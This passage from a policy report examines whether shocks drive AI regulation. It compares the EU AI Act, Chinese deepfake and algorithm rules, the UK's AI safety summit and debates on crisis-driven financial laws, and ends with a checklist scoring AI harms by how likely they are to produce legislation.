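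The White House's actions may also have reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of the testing he wanted "informally", though he took this as a reason to put the testing into law. Other members could use the accord as a reason to wait, much as BP's compensation fund eased demands for a new law after Deepwater Horizon.

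The new Congress will help to distinguish between these explanations, because the election will be over and Democrats will run the committees, while Trump will still be president. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push legislators towards lighter rules. If a strong bill passes both chambers and Trump vetoes it, presidential opposition will look decisive. If Democrats cannot get such a bill out of committee because they disagree about state laws, the dispute over preemption was more important than it now appears.

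## Do shocks work the same way outside the United States?

Some of the obstacles to a federal AI law in 2026 were specific to the United States, such as a presidential veto and a Senate in which one member can hold up a bill. The European Union, China and the United Kingdom make rules differently, so they can be used to test whether the theory describes governments in general or mainly Congress.

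### The EU AI Act began with a plan

In the EU, the European Commission formally proposes most laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on a single text. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and no single disaster prompted it.

The European Commission appointed an expert group on AI in 2018. A year later its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. In that time the Commission published only a discussion paper, which drew responses from more than 1,200 people and organisations. It proposed the legislation 14 months after the paper.

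*Artificial intelligence on the European Commission's agenda* (Cvetkovska, 2021) applied Kingdon's streams to 20 documents and articles from this period. The press had written about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook data, and about deaths caused by driverless cars. The Commission documents in the sample mentioned neither. Cvetkovska concluded that von der Leyen's 2019 priorities mattered most and focusing events mattered less. A new Commission takes office every five years, so entrepreneurs can plan for this kind of policy window.

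The study is a bachelor's thesis with a small sample, and its argument is partly circular because it treats the Commission both as the policy entrepreneur and as the institution whose attention needs explaining. This leaves open why the Commission wanted a law. Ronit Justo-Hanani's 2022 article in *Policy Sciences* gives a fuller explanation based on global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure and the preferences of actors within Europe. According to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*, Paul drew on policy documents and interviews with experts at the Commission and in its expert group. Paul presents the Act's risk-based approach as a way to build a competitive common market, a motive similar to that of the American carmakers of the 1960s.

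Europe did have an algorithmic scandal around this time. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by relying on risk-scoring software. Campaigners have cited the case ever since, but the Commission had already been preparing its proposal for more than a year.

### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council were still working on the AI Act. The release fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event in two ways: it was sudden, and officials learned of it when everyone else did. Otherwise it fit poorly, because OpenAI had planned it and no particular community had suffered harm. It worked more like a dramatic demonstration, although nobody had designed it to alarm people.

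It also exposed a gap in the Commission's draft, which sorted AI systems by use. The draft banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. The model behind ChatGPT can write a poem or screen job applicants, so it had no obvious place in this scheme. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models.

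The EU's rules on general-purpose AI were only partly a response to ChatGPT. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2021, had drafted an article on general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT's release. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release. That text already extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the details later.

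The Parliament's position changed more. In April 2023 twelve of its members who were working on the Act published an open letter promising rules specifically for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. They were responding to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development. The Parliament put such rules into its version of the Act in June. France, Germany and Italy objected in November and asked for codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany wanted to protect Aleph Alpha, both promising model developers. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023.

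Under the final Act, all providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how their models work. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Providers of those models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

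Without ChatGPT, the EU AI Act would probably still have covered general-purpose AI, but in vaguer terms. European legislators could respond to ChatGPT's release because they had a bill open for amendment, while Congress had no comparable bill.

### The planned rules have slipped

The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. In mid-2026 the EU changed some of the dates through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

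| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus; some older systems must mark the content they generate |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 |
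| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they had published one standard by October 2026.

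The Omnibus also eases the duties of smaller organisations (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Critics who think the Act demands too much were not satisfied. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time.

The parts of the Act that owe most to a shock have therefore taken effect before the parts that the Commission planned. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the ban on "nudification" tools that followed the Grok scandal began to apply on 2 December 2026. The high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 proposal will not apply until December 2027. Political attention may have helped, but another explanation is that the earlier rules did not have to wait for technical standards. A ban needs none, and model developers can follow a voluntary code of practice until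 standards are ready.

### China and the face-swapping app

China's early AI rules came mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator that is part of both the government and the Communist Party. The CAC can issue binding rules without a legislative vote. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) worked backwards from the text of two of these rules to find where their provisions came from.

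The rules on synthetic media go back to February 2019, when an internet user put one actress's face onto another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip spread widely, and the user apologised within two days. In April a legislative subcommittee revising the civil code announced an amendment against using such technology to infringe people's rights over their likeness.

That August an app called Zao let anyone do something similar with their own face, and within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Users and journalists criticised its privacy risks. In November the CAC and two ministries issued rules that banned the use of deep learning to spread "fake news" and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hurried response to Zao. The evidence is mainly the timing, although the CAC's website reposted an analysis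 praising the rules for meeting the public's "urgent demands". Early in 2019 the CAC had already asked an industry alliance to study deepfakes, so Zao probably affected the timing of the rules more than the idea of regulating deepfakes.

The hurried rules were vague, and their replacement took three more years. Meanwhile, the research institute of the technology company Tencent argued in May 2020 that "deepfake" was an unfair name for a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted the new name and something like Tencent's broad definition, which covered AI-generated text and image editing as well as face swaps. Tencent may have helped bring more of its own products under regulation, though the regulators could have been planning a broad rule anyway.

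On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, the CAC and two ministries signed the final rules, which are binding and cover AI-generated text. Providers must watermark generated content and remind users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice.

ChatGPT still prompted more regulation in China. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that would have required both training data and a model's output to be "true and accurate". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final version, published that July, required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

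### The delivery riders

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of China's food delivery riders. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled almost the whole market, and their algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid fines. The article drew on dozens of interviews and years of research by Chinese sociologists. It had more than three million views on the social network Weibo within a month, according to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022).

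The companies responded the next day. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexibility, and Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which many people saw as passing the problem on to the customer. In July 2021 seven government bodies told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" and to set more moderate time limits. In August the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, including a clause on pay and rest for workers scheduled by algorithms. The rules took effect in March 2022.

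This is unusually good evidence that a scandal changed a rule. The clause had little to do with the CAC's normal work, and people who advised on the drafting told Sheehan that it was included because of the article and the outcry. Few of the American cases have such direct testimony.

But the scandal added only one clause to rules that had a different origin. The Party had worried since 2016 about Toutiao, a popular news app whose algorithm chose stories to match readers' tastes. The company's founder said publicly that the app needed no editor-in-chief and would not promote any values. The Party's main newspaper attacked this position, and regulators later had the app removed from app stores for three weeks. Most of the 2022 rules deal with who decides what people read. The riders benefited because a suitable regulation was already coming, much as right-to-know campaigners had benefited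 from the Superfund renewal.

How much the riders benefited is uncertain. Meituan told the regulator that its algorithm calculates four delivery times and shows the longest, and an engineering manager at one of the companies said changing the algorithm became a top priority. Sheehan did not measure the effect on riders and cites anecdotal evidence that their work remains gruelling.

### Why a government without competitive elections responds to scandal

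The Party fears unrest even though it can't lose an election. The CAC is especially sensitive to public anger because its job is to monitor and censor online discussion. According to Sheehan and Du, the authorities have long dealt with social grievances by arresting protest organisers while writing policy to remove the cause. Police detained riders who led strikes over the conditions the new rules were meant to improve.

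The timing of the *Renwu* article also mattered. A few years earlier, when the government was promoting Chinese technology companies, censors might have suppressed it. In late 2020 the government was turning against those companies. It stopped the stock market listing of Ant, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, and later fined Meituan $530 million. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had changed, although voters played no part in the change.

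Censorship also distorts the evidence. In the United States, researchers can look for shocks that produced no law, but in China the authorities may have deleted reports of the most embarrassing ones before the public heard of them. The Chinese scandals that researchers can study are therefore mostly those that suited the government or did not threaten it, which probably makes the government look more responsive than it is.

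No comparable scandal seems to explain China's current plans. As of November 2026, China had no comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November an official of the state planning agency promised to speed up work on one, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The official spoke at a press conference on the new five-year plan and, in Caixin's account, mentioned no incident. The justice minister had made a similar promise in the spring, and the cabinet had listed an AI law in its legislative programme as early as 2023. Academics have been drafting versions of the law, including one from Zhejiang University in October.

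China's legislature also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Chinese government had proposed the body in 2025, and the agreement came out of ordinary diplomacy, unlike the nuclear treaties of 1986, which followed an accident. If China passes a broad AI law, it will probably come out of routine policymaking, like the EU's, rather than follow an accident.

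### Britain holds a summit

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. No major laboratory paused, and a week after the letter the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law for the time being.

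The government's tone then changed quickly. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. In late May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few days later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, and eight days after that, on 7 June, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concludes that a sense of crisis and a story about a threat to humanity led the UK to shift its approach.

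Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Their declaration recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but was not binding. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, which relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris in February 2025, the UK and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. That month, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

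Legislation moved more slowly. Shortly before Bletchley, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and won a large majority in July 2024. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, mentioned such rules but included no AI bill. By the end of 2025, more than two years after Bletchley, the government had not introduced one.

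The British case counts against the idea that veto points are the main obstacle to frontier AI laws. A British government with a large majority can pass almost any bill it wants, so ministers evidently did not want this one enough. They were courting AI investment, and a strict law would have risked a quarrel with the Trump administration. The summit and the institute cost little and offended no one with power, which is also true of most of what Washington did in 2026.

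Britain, like the United States, legislated against a more familiar harm first. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent.

### Did ChatGPT strengthen the companies?

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argue that ChatGPT's release was a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies. Campaigners usually assume that a shock puts an industry on the defensive, as the GM scandal did in 1966. Khanal and colleagues extend their argument in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026) to the companies' roles across all three of Kingdon's streams and at different stages of policymaking.

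The largest technology companies operate across many sectors and countries, according to an article from the National University of Singapore, where Taeihagh works. Oil and drug companies lobby too, but mostly about their own industries. Technology companies can influence how people define a problem and which solutions look practical, and they also control much of the technology that governments want to use. After a release like ChatGPT, officials urgently need expertise, and the companies developing the technology have most of it.

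Events in Britain fit this argument well. Sunak consulted the heads of three laboratories before he announced the summit, and his new institute needed the laboratories' cooperation to test their models. Tencent similarly influenced how Chinese officials describe a problem by getting them to adopt the term "deep synthesis."

The argument is weaker if power means getting the final rule a company wants. ChatGPT's release helped add duties for general-purpose models to the EU AI Act, which several companies and three governments had resisted. Tencent got its way on the name but may not have on the scope. Companies seem to gain most where officials have no bill in progress and must ask the industry what to do. Where a regulator or legislature already has a text, as in Brussels in 2023, a shock can leave companies with more duties than before.

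## Are rules made after a shock good rules?

A law passed quickly after a shock may tackle the wrong cause or cost more than the harm it prevents. Legislating after disasters is an old practice. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists mining accidents, railway accidents and cholera among its nineteenth-century triggers. Critics of such laws argue that public fear can exceed the evidence and that legislators act before they know what went wrong.

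### How alarm can outrun the evidence

People often judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this shortcut can feed on itself. When some people talk about a danger, others find it easier to imagine, believe in it more and talk about it too. Kuran and Sunstein call this an "availability cascade", and it usually combines two processes:

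- **Informational cascade.** People who know little about a risk adopt what others seem to believe.
- **Reputational cascade.** People repeat the common view, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they fear disapproval.

An informational cascade can mislead people who are reasoning sensibly. Suppose residents think a site is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each has a private clue that is right two times in three. They speak in turn. If the first two say "dangerous", a third whose clue points to "safe" should still say "dangerous", because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that faces the same choice and gives the same answer. If the site is safe, there is a one in nine chance that the first two clues are both wrong, in which case a hundred residents may call it dangerous because of those two clues.

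The 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, shows how campaigners can start a cascade. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from unfinished animal tests by the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to estimate that one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump.

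The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure. By the time the agency issued its first correction, demand for apples had collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States. Kuran and Sunstein think few officials wanted to urge patience, because they might have looked indifferent to children's health.

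The public health scientists David Rall and Philip Landrigan disputed this account in 1998, arguing that the case against Alar rested on solid science. Regulators commonly start to worry when the lifetime cancer risk from a food reaches about one in a million, and even the EPA's lowest estimate for Alar was four times that. The campaigners exaggerated the danger, but withdrawing Alar may still have been reasonable.

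Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, the chemical dump whose discovery led to the Superfund law. A study reporting chromosome damage in residents reached the press before other scientists had reviewed and rejected it. In 1982 the EPA analysed 6,000 samples from the evacuated area and elsewhere and found no evidence of contamination in the evacuated area. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved a significant risk to anyone, although by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up dumps across the country. But later research by New York's health department found that babies born at Love Canal before the evacuation were about 40% more likely to be premature than babies in upstate New York generally. The law also covered many other dumps, so its value does not depend on how dangerous Love Canal was.

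These examples can't show how often cascades lead to bad rules, because Kuran and Sunstein chose cases in which they thought regulation had outrun the evidence. They accept that the same process often does good by drawing attention to neglected problems. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that the public isn't always wrong when it disagrees with experts. Experts tend to count deaths, while other people also care whether a risk is involuntary or falls on children.

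There is better evidence that vivid fears make people insensitive to probability. In one experiment reported in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), people would pay no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water when the risk was ten times greater. In another, people demanded about as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain shock. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten, so the strength of public alarm is a poor guide to how much governments should spend on preventing one.

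### Romano's case against crisis laws

Officials who act quickly may also act before they know what caused the shock, as they did after TWA Flight 800 crashed in July 1996. Many people suspected a bomb. A White House commission proposed new airport security measures 45 days after its creation, and President Clinton soon signed most of them into law, at a direct cost of about $400 million a year. Investigators later concluded that fuel vapour had probably exploded in a tank. Kuran and Sunstein feared that airport delays would push some travellers into cars, which are more dangerous. The attacks of September 2001 showed that terrorism was a real threat to airlines, but the officials in 1996 had responded to the wrong cause.

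Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has made the fullest case that such mistakes are typical of financial law. She began with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act created a board to oversee auditors and required most public companies to have an auditor check their internal controls (their procedures for preventing theft and false accounts). It also required independent audit committees and banned auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audited.

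Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, showed that policy entrepreneurs had been promoting several of the act's ideas for years. She argued that some had little to do with Enron's failure, and that published research had already suggested they would not help investors much. Kingdon called this coupling, but Romano presents it as a defect, because policy entrepreneurs may have designed a ready proposal for a different problem.

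Romano later generalised this into an "iron law of financial regulation". After a financial crisis, Congress passes a law that adds regulation, which is then hard to repeal because a repeal faces the same committees, chambers and possible veto as any other bill. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) treats her theory as the leading version of a wider view that such statutes are hasty "bubble laws". Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* cites as evidence the eight years Congress took to exempt only the smallest companies from the audit of internal controls. It also cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis and called for 400 new rules. Regulators had missed 104 deadlines by the act's first anniversary.

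### Would an expiry date help?

Legislators will always feel they must act in a crisis, so Romano proposes making them review the resulting laws later. Each crisis law would contain a sunset clause, so it would expire after about five or six years unless Congress renewed it. The law would also specify how to judge its success. A panel of independent experts would then recommend renewal, revision or repeal, and if the relevant committees did nothing, the recommendation would go automatically to a vote of the full chamber. Romano would also let regulators grant exemptions and run small experiments, so that the panel could compare outcomes under different rules.

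*Regulating After Crises* (2011) notes that the legal scholars Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein had also suggested sunset clauses for laws like Sarbanes-Oxley. Sunset clauses have had mixed results. In the late 1970s, 35 states passed sunset laws to review their agencies. Romano cites studies that found improvements in how agencies worked, but the states abolished no major agency, and by 1990 enthusiasm had faded because the reviews took so much time and money. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 with an expiry date on 16 of its surveillance provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

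A sunset clause can also lead to changes that have little to do with expert review. Campaigners used the first renewal of the Superfund taxes to pass their right-to-know law. The taxes lapsed again in 1995, and Congress did not restore any of them until 2021, although many polluted sites remained. Expiry forces a decision, but the outcome depends on who has more power at the time. An AI law with a five-year sunset would be easier to correct as the technology changed, but its supporters would have to win a second vote to keep it.

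### Is the iron law true?

Romano tested part of her theory in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024). She classed ten of 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010 as crisis-driven, meaning that Congress passed them during a banking crisis or within two years of its end. She counted restrictive words such as "shall" and "must", and found an average of 1,220 in the crisis laws, compared with 339 in the others. The crisis laws also had nearly three times as many conditional words, such as "unless" and "except", which she used as a measure of complexity.

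In his *Discussion* of the paper, the economist Francesco Trebbi (2024) doubted that this established an iron law and pointed out that the paper rests on only three crises. If currency and inflation crises counted too, there would be 12, covering 32 of the 102 years he considered. He also showed that word counts can miss deregulation. In the oil and gas industry, a measure based on companies' compliance spending showed a loosening of the rules after 2005 that the word count missed. Romano replies that the two kinds of measure are correlated overall, and that compliance spending data do not go back far enough to cover her older statutes.

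More importantly, Trebbi argues that long and complicated rules may reflect what officials learned from the crisis. To prove that a provision was a mistake, a researcher would have to work out what the right one would have been, and Romano's word counts don't do this. She accepts that her theory doesn't imply that extra regulation or complexity is bad policy. A later paper of hers, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, comes closer to measuring quality. It finds that crisis-driven banking laws often had no legislative hearing and reached the House floor under rules that limited amendments. Less scrutiny makes errors more likely, but it doesn't show how many there were.

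### Coates and Coffee reply

John Coates, a Harvard law professor and former general counsel of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has defended Sarbanes-Oxley for almost two decades. In *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007), he called the auditing board the law's most important part. Romano had explicitly left the board out of her 2005 critique and attacked the law's corporate governance rules, so the two were partly arguing about different sections of the law.

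Coates and Romano disagree more directly about internal controls. Coates argues that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies disclose weaknesses in their controls and left investors to react, rather than telling companies which controls to have. The first version of the audit rules was expensive, but the new board relaxed them in 2007. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reports that most respondents to a later SEC survey said the changes had saved money, at least 25% a year. Coates and Srinivasan argue that Congress had planned for this by letting the board revise its own requirements. Romano answers that much of the revision came only after Congress acted or threatened to act.

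Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the act. Financial reporting seemed to have improved and costs had fallen, but the research was too weak to show whether the law caused the improvement or whether its benefits exceeded its costs. They think the act remained unpopular with politicians partly because prevented frauds are harder to count than audit fees. The benefits of a law on AI catastrophes would be even harder to measure, since the main one would be the absence of a very rare event.

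By 2025 Coates was more confident. In *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that corrections to published accounts rose at first, as audits improved, and then fell. He cited a 2013 government survey in which 80% of companies thought the audit of their controls had improved those controls. He also said the record number of companies that went public in 2021 disproved the claim that the act discouraged companies from doing so. That goes too far, because 2021 was a boom year with very low interest rates, and even more companies might have gone public without the act. Still, Romano's description of the act as a "case study of legislative failure" is hard to support when ten years of research could not establish that its costs exceeded its benefits.

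John Coffee of Columbia University disagrees that legislators would do better to wait for calm. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012), he argues that investors, much like the public in Wilson's account, are too scattered to resist an organised industry until a crisis gives political entrepreneurs a chance to mobilise them. Afterwards the industry regains its influence, regulators enforce the law timidly, and legislators weaken it. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In his view, the main danger is that laws passed after a crisis will erode.

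Romano responds that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby on the other side in quiet years. She also finds that the volume of banking regulation has grown for a century with only short dips, rather than rising and falling in a wave. But the two theories are about different things, since the total number of rules can keep growing while the few that cost the industry most become weaker.

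Outside finance, neither pattern always holds. Congress soon banned the compulsory seat-belt interlock, which annoyed drivers. Federal standards on steering columns and door locks lasted for decades, and drivers seldom thought about them. How easily a rule can be repealed therefore seems to depend less on whether it came from a crisis than on who notices the burden it imposes.

### Oil spills and other results

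*Recalibrating risk*, the last chapter of the book *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), draws on ten case studies of responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses varied widely in quality. Some reforms were cosmetic and disguised inaction. Others gave companies better incentives, required more openness, reorganised agencies or tightened standards. This variation counts against any general verdict on laws made after crises, though studies of crises alone cannot show whether rules made in calmer times work better.

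The results of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 are easier to measure than those of most safety laws. Coast Guard records show that about 8.4 million gallons of oil spilled in US navigable waters in 1985, 7.9 million in 1990 and 1.4 million in 2000. The act immediately raised shipowners' liability, which gave them a new reason to be careful.

However, the law does not account for the whole fall. A single tanker accident off Texas caused more than half of the 1990 total. Large tanker spills were also becoming rarer worldwide before the law existed, falling from about 25 a year in the 1970s to nine in the 1980s. The best-known requirement, double hulls, applied fully only from 2015, so it explains little of the early improvement. Double hulls do appear to work, though. Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that they reduced the average size of a spill by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge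 accidents. The American rule also helped prompt an international one in 1992, so the rest of the world is an imperfect comparison.

In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon well spilled far more oil than all the tankers in American waters had in the previous two decades. The 1990 act had made companies liable for offshore spills, but its main engineering rule, the double-hull requirement, applied only to ships. This supports Romano's warning that laws passed after a crisis are designed around the last disaster, but it does not show that requiring double hulls was a mistake.

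*Policy Shock* also considers how governments can prepare to learn from crises. One way is to have investigators in place before an accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board examines crashes and recommends changes but does not write the rules, so it has no regulations of its own to defend. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022, did similar work on major hacks until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A similar inquiry into the Hugging Face breach could have given Congress an account independent of both companies.

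### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people who want strict AI rules expect a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable incident, to make such rules possible. They reason that without one, legislators struggle to take an unfamiliar danger seriously and lobbyists can easily defeat an abstract argument. The *Exxon Valdez* spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress, is a good precedent. But other shocks, from Three Mile Island to the Hugging Face breach, have produced no comparable statute.

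One well-supported objection is that people will disagree about what an incident means. The breach, for example, led Hugging Face's own chief executive to ask for fewer restrictions on some models. Companies, critics and officials could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on which events would show that safeguards had failed. Incident-reporting laws do a little of this, but California's SB 53 excludes some near misses that cause no injury, even though these provide warning with the least harm.

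Others object that the response depends more on preparation than on the incident. This is largely right, since most of the major laws that followed environmental disasters drew on earlier proposals. But Romano's work suggests that a bill drafted in advance may not fit the event. The AI Kill Switch Act, which exempts structured tests, is an example. Advocates therefore need to revise their drafts after an incident, even though this uses some of the time they saved.

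There is also a moral objection, that it is wrong to hope people will be hurt so that a bill can pass. Preparing for an accident, as a fire service does, is different, but that distinction is hard to maintain if advocates put off useful work because they expect a better moment later. Advocates also have less reason to wait, since SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both passed without an AI disaster. And no one can choose the size of an accident, so one large enough to move Congress might be the kind of catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent.

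Nate Soares doubts that governments would respond well even to a large shock. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to be catastrophic. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022), he used COVID-19 as a test. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought a ban should have been easier than restricting AI, because the industry behind the research is small and governments pay for much of it.

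The comparison is fair but not conclusive. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic was connected to a laboratory, so governments never agreed on a cause that would justify a ban. In May 2025 Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, but that is less than a ban and came five years late. The Montreal Protocol is a better result than one would expect from Soares's argument, since governments restricted a profitable product before the science was settled. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, while a company that wants to build the most capable AI has no obvious substitute.

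David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, is more hopeful that political leaders can act without a disaster. He argues that they may restrict AI once they understand that it could kill them and their families too. This would be an unusually direct motive, since most regulation protects people other than the leaders themselves. The White House's reaction to Mythos shows that officials can act on a danger before anyone is hurt, though they worried more about banks and national security than about their own survival.

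The history of nuclear weapons gives less support to Krueger's argument. American and Soviet leaders knew that a nuclear war could kill them, and they still built tens of thousands of warheads. They agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Fear for their own lives may have mattered, but it took a near miss to make them act on it. Self-preservation also motivates only leaders who believe in the danger, and in September 2026 Trump was calling the issue a hoax.

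## Which kinds of AI harm are likely to move legislation next?

The theory and the cases suggest seven features that make a harm more likely to lead to binding rules. A checklist of these features can be tested only if two people using it would give the same harm the same score.

### A seven-point checklist

A harm earns one point for each statement that is true of its best-known episode or campaign.

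- **Identifiable victims.** A named person, or a relative, has publicly described an injury that has already happened. Predicted harm scores zero, and so does damage to companies alone.
- **Suddenness.** The harm happened within a few days, and the public and officials learned of it within a week.
- **Clear blame.** The accused party accepts that its conduct or product caused the harm, or a court or official investigator has found that it did.
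- **Ready remedy.** An American law already imposes the same kind of duty, or most of the affected companies already follow it voluntarily.
- **Existing legal power.** An official body has used a current law against the harm, or has formally said that it could.
- **Support across parties.** A Democrat and a Republican have sponsored the same bill, or most members of each party have voted for one.
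- **Weak organised opposition.** No trade association, major company or head of government is campaigning to defeat the main remedy.

The scores below use the facts as they stood before the main result, or in early December 2026 if there has been none.

| Harm | Victims | Sudden | Blame | Remedy | Power | Parties | Weak opposition | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | FCC ruling; many state laws, some struck down |
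| Sexual deepfakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Federal and state laws |
| AI hacking and loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Federal orders and pledges; no federal statute |
| Job loss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Disclosure rules in three states |
| Data centres' local effects | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Mixed results in the states |
| Biological misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Federal order, later revoked |
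| Chatbots and children | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | State laws; federal bills stalled |
| Cloned singers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tennessee law; federal bill blocked |
| Algorithmic discrimination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Colorado law, weakened before it took effect |

The checklist predicts legislation well for harms at the top and bottom of the table but poorly for those in between. Congress has passed no statute on AI hacking or loss of control, which scored five, while states quickly passed laws on chatbots and cloned singers, which scored three. States have also regulated frontier models without waiting for a federal law. The Illinois act that Governor JB Pritzker signed in summer 2026 requires independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

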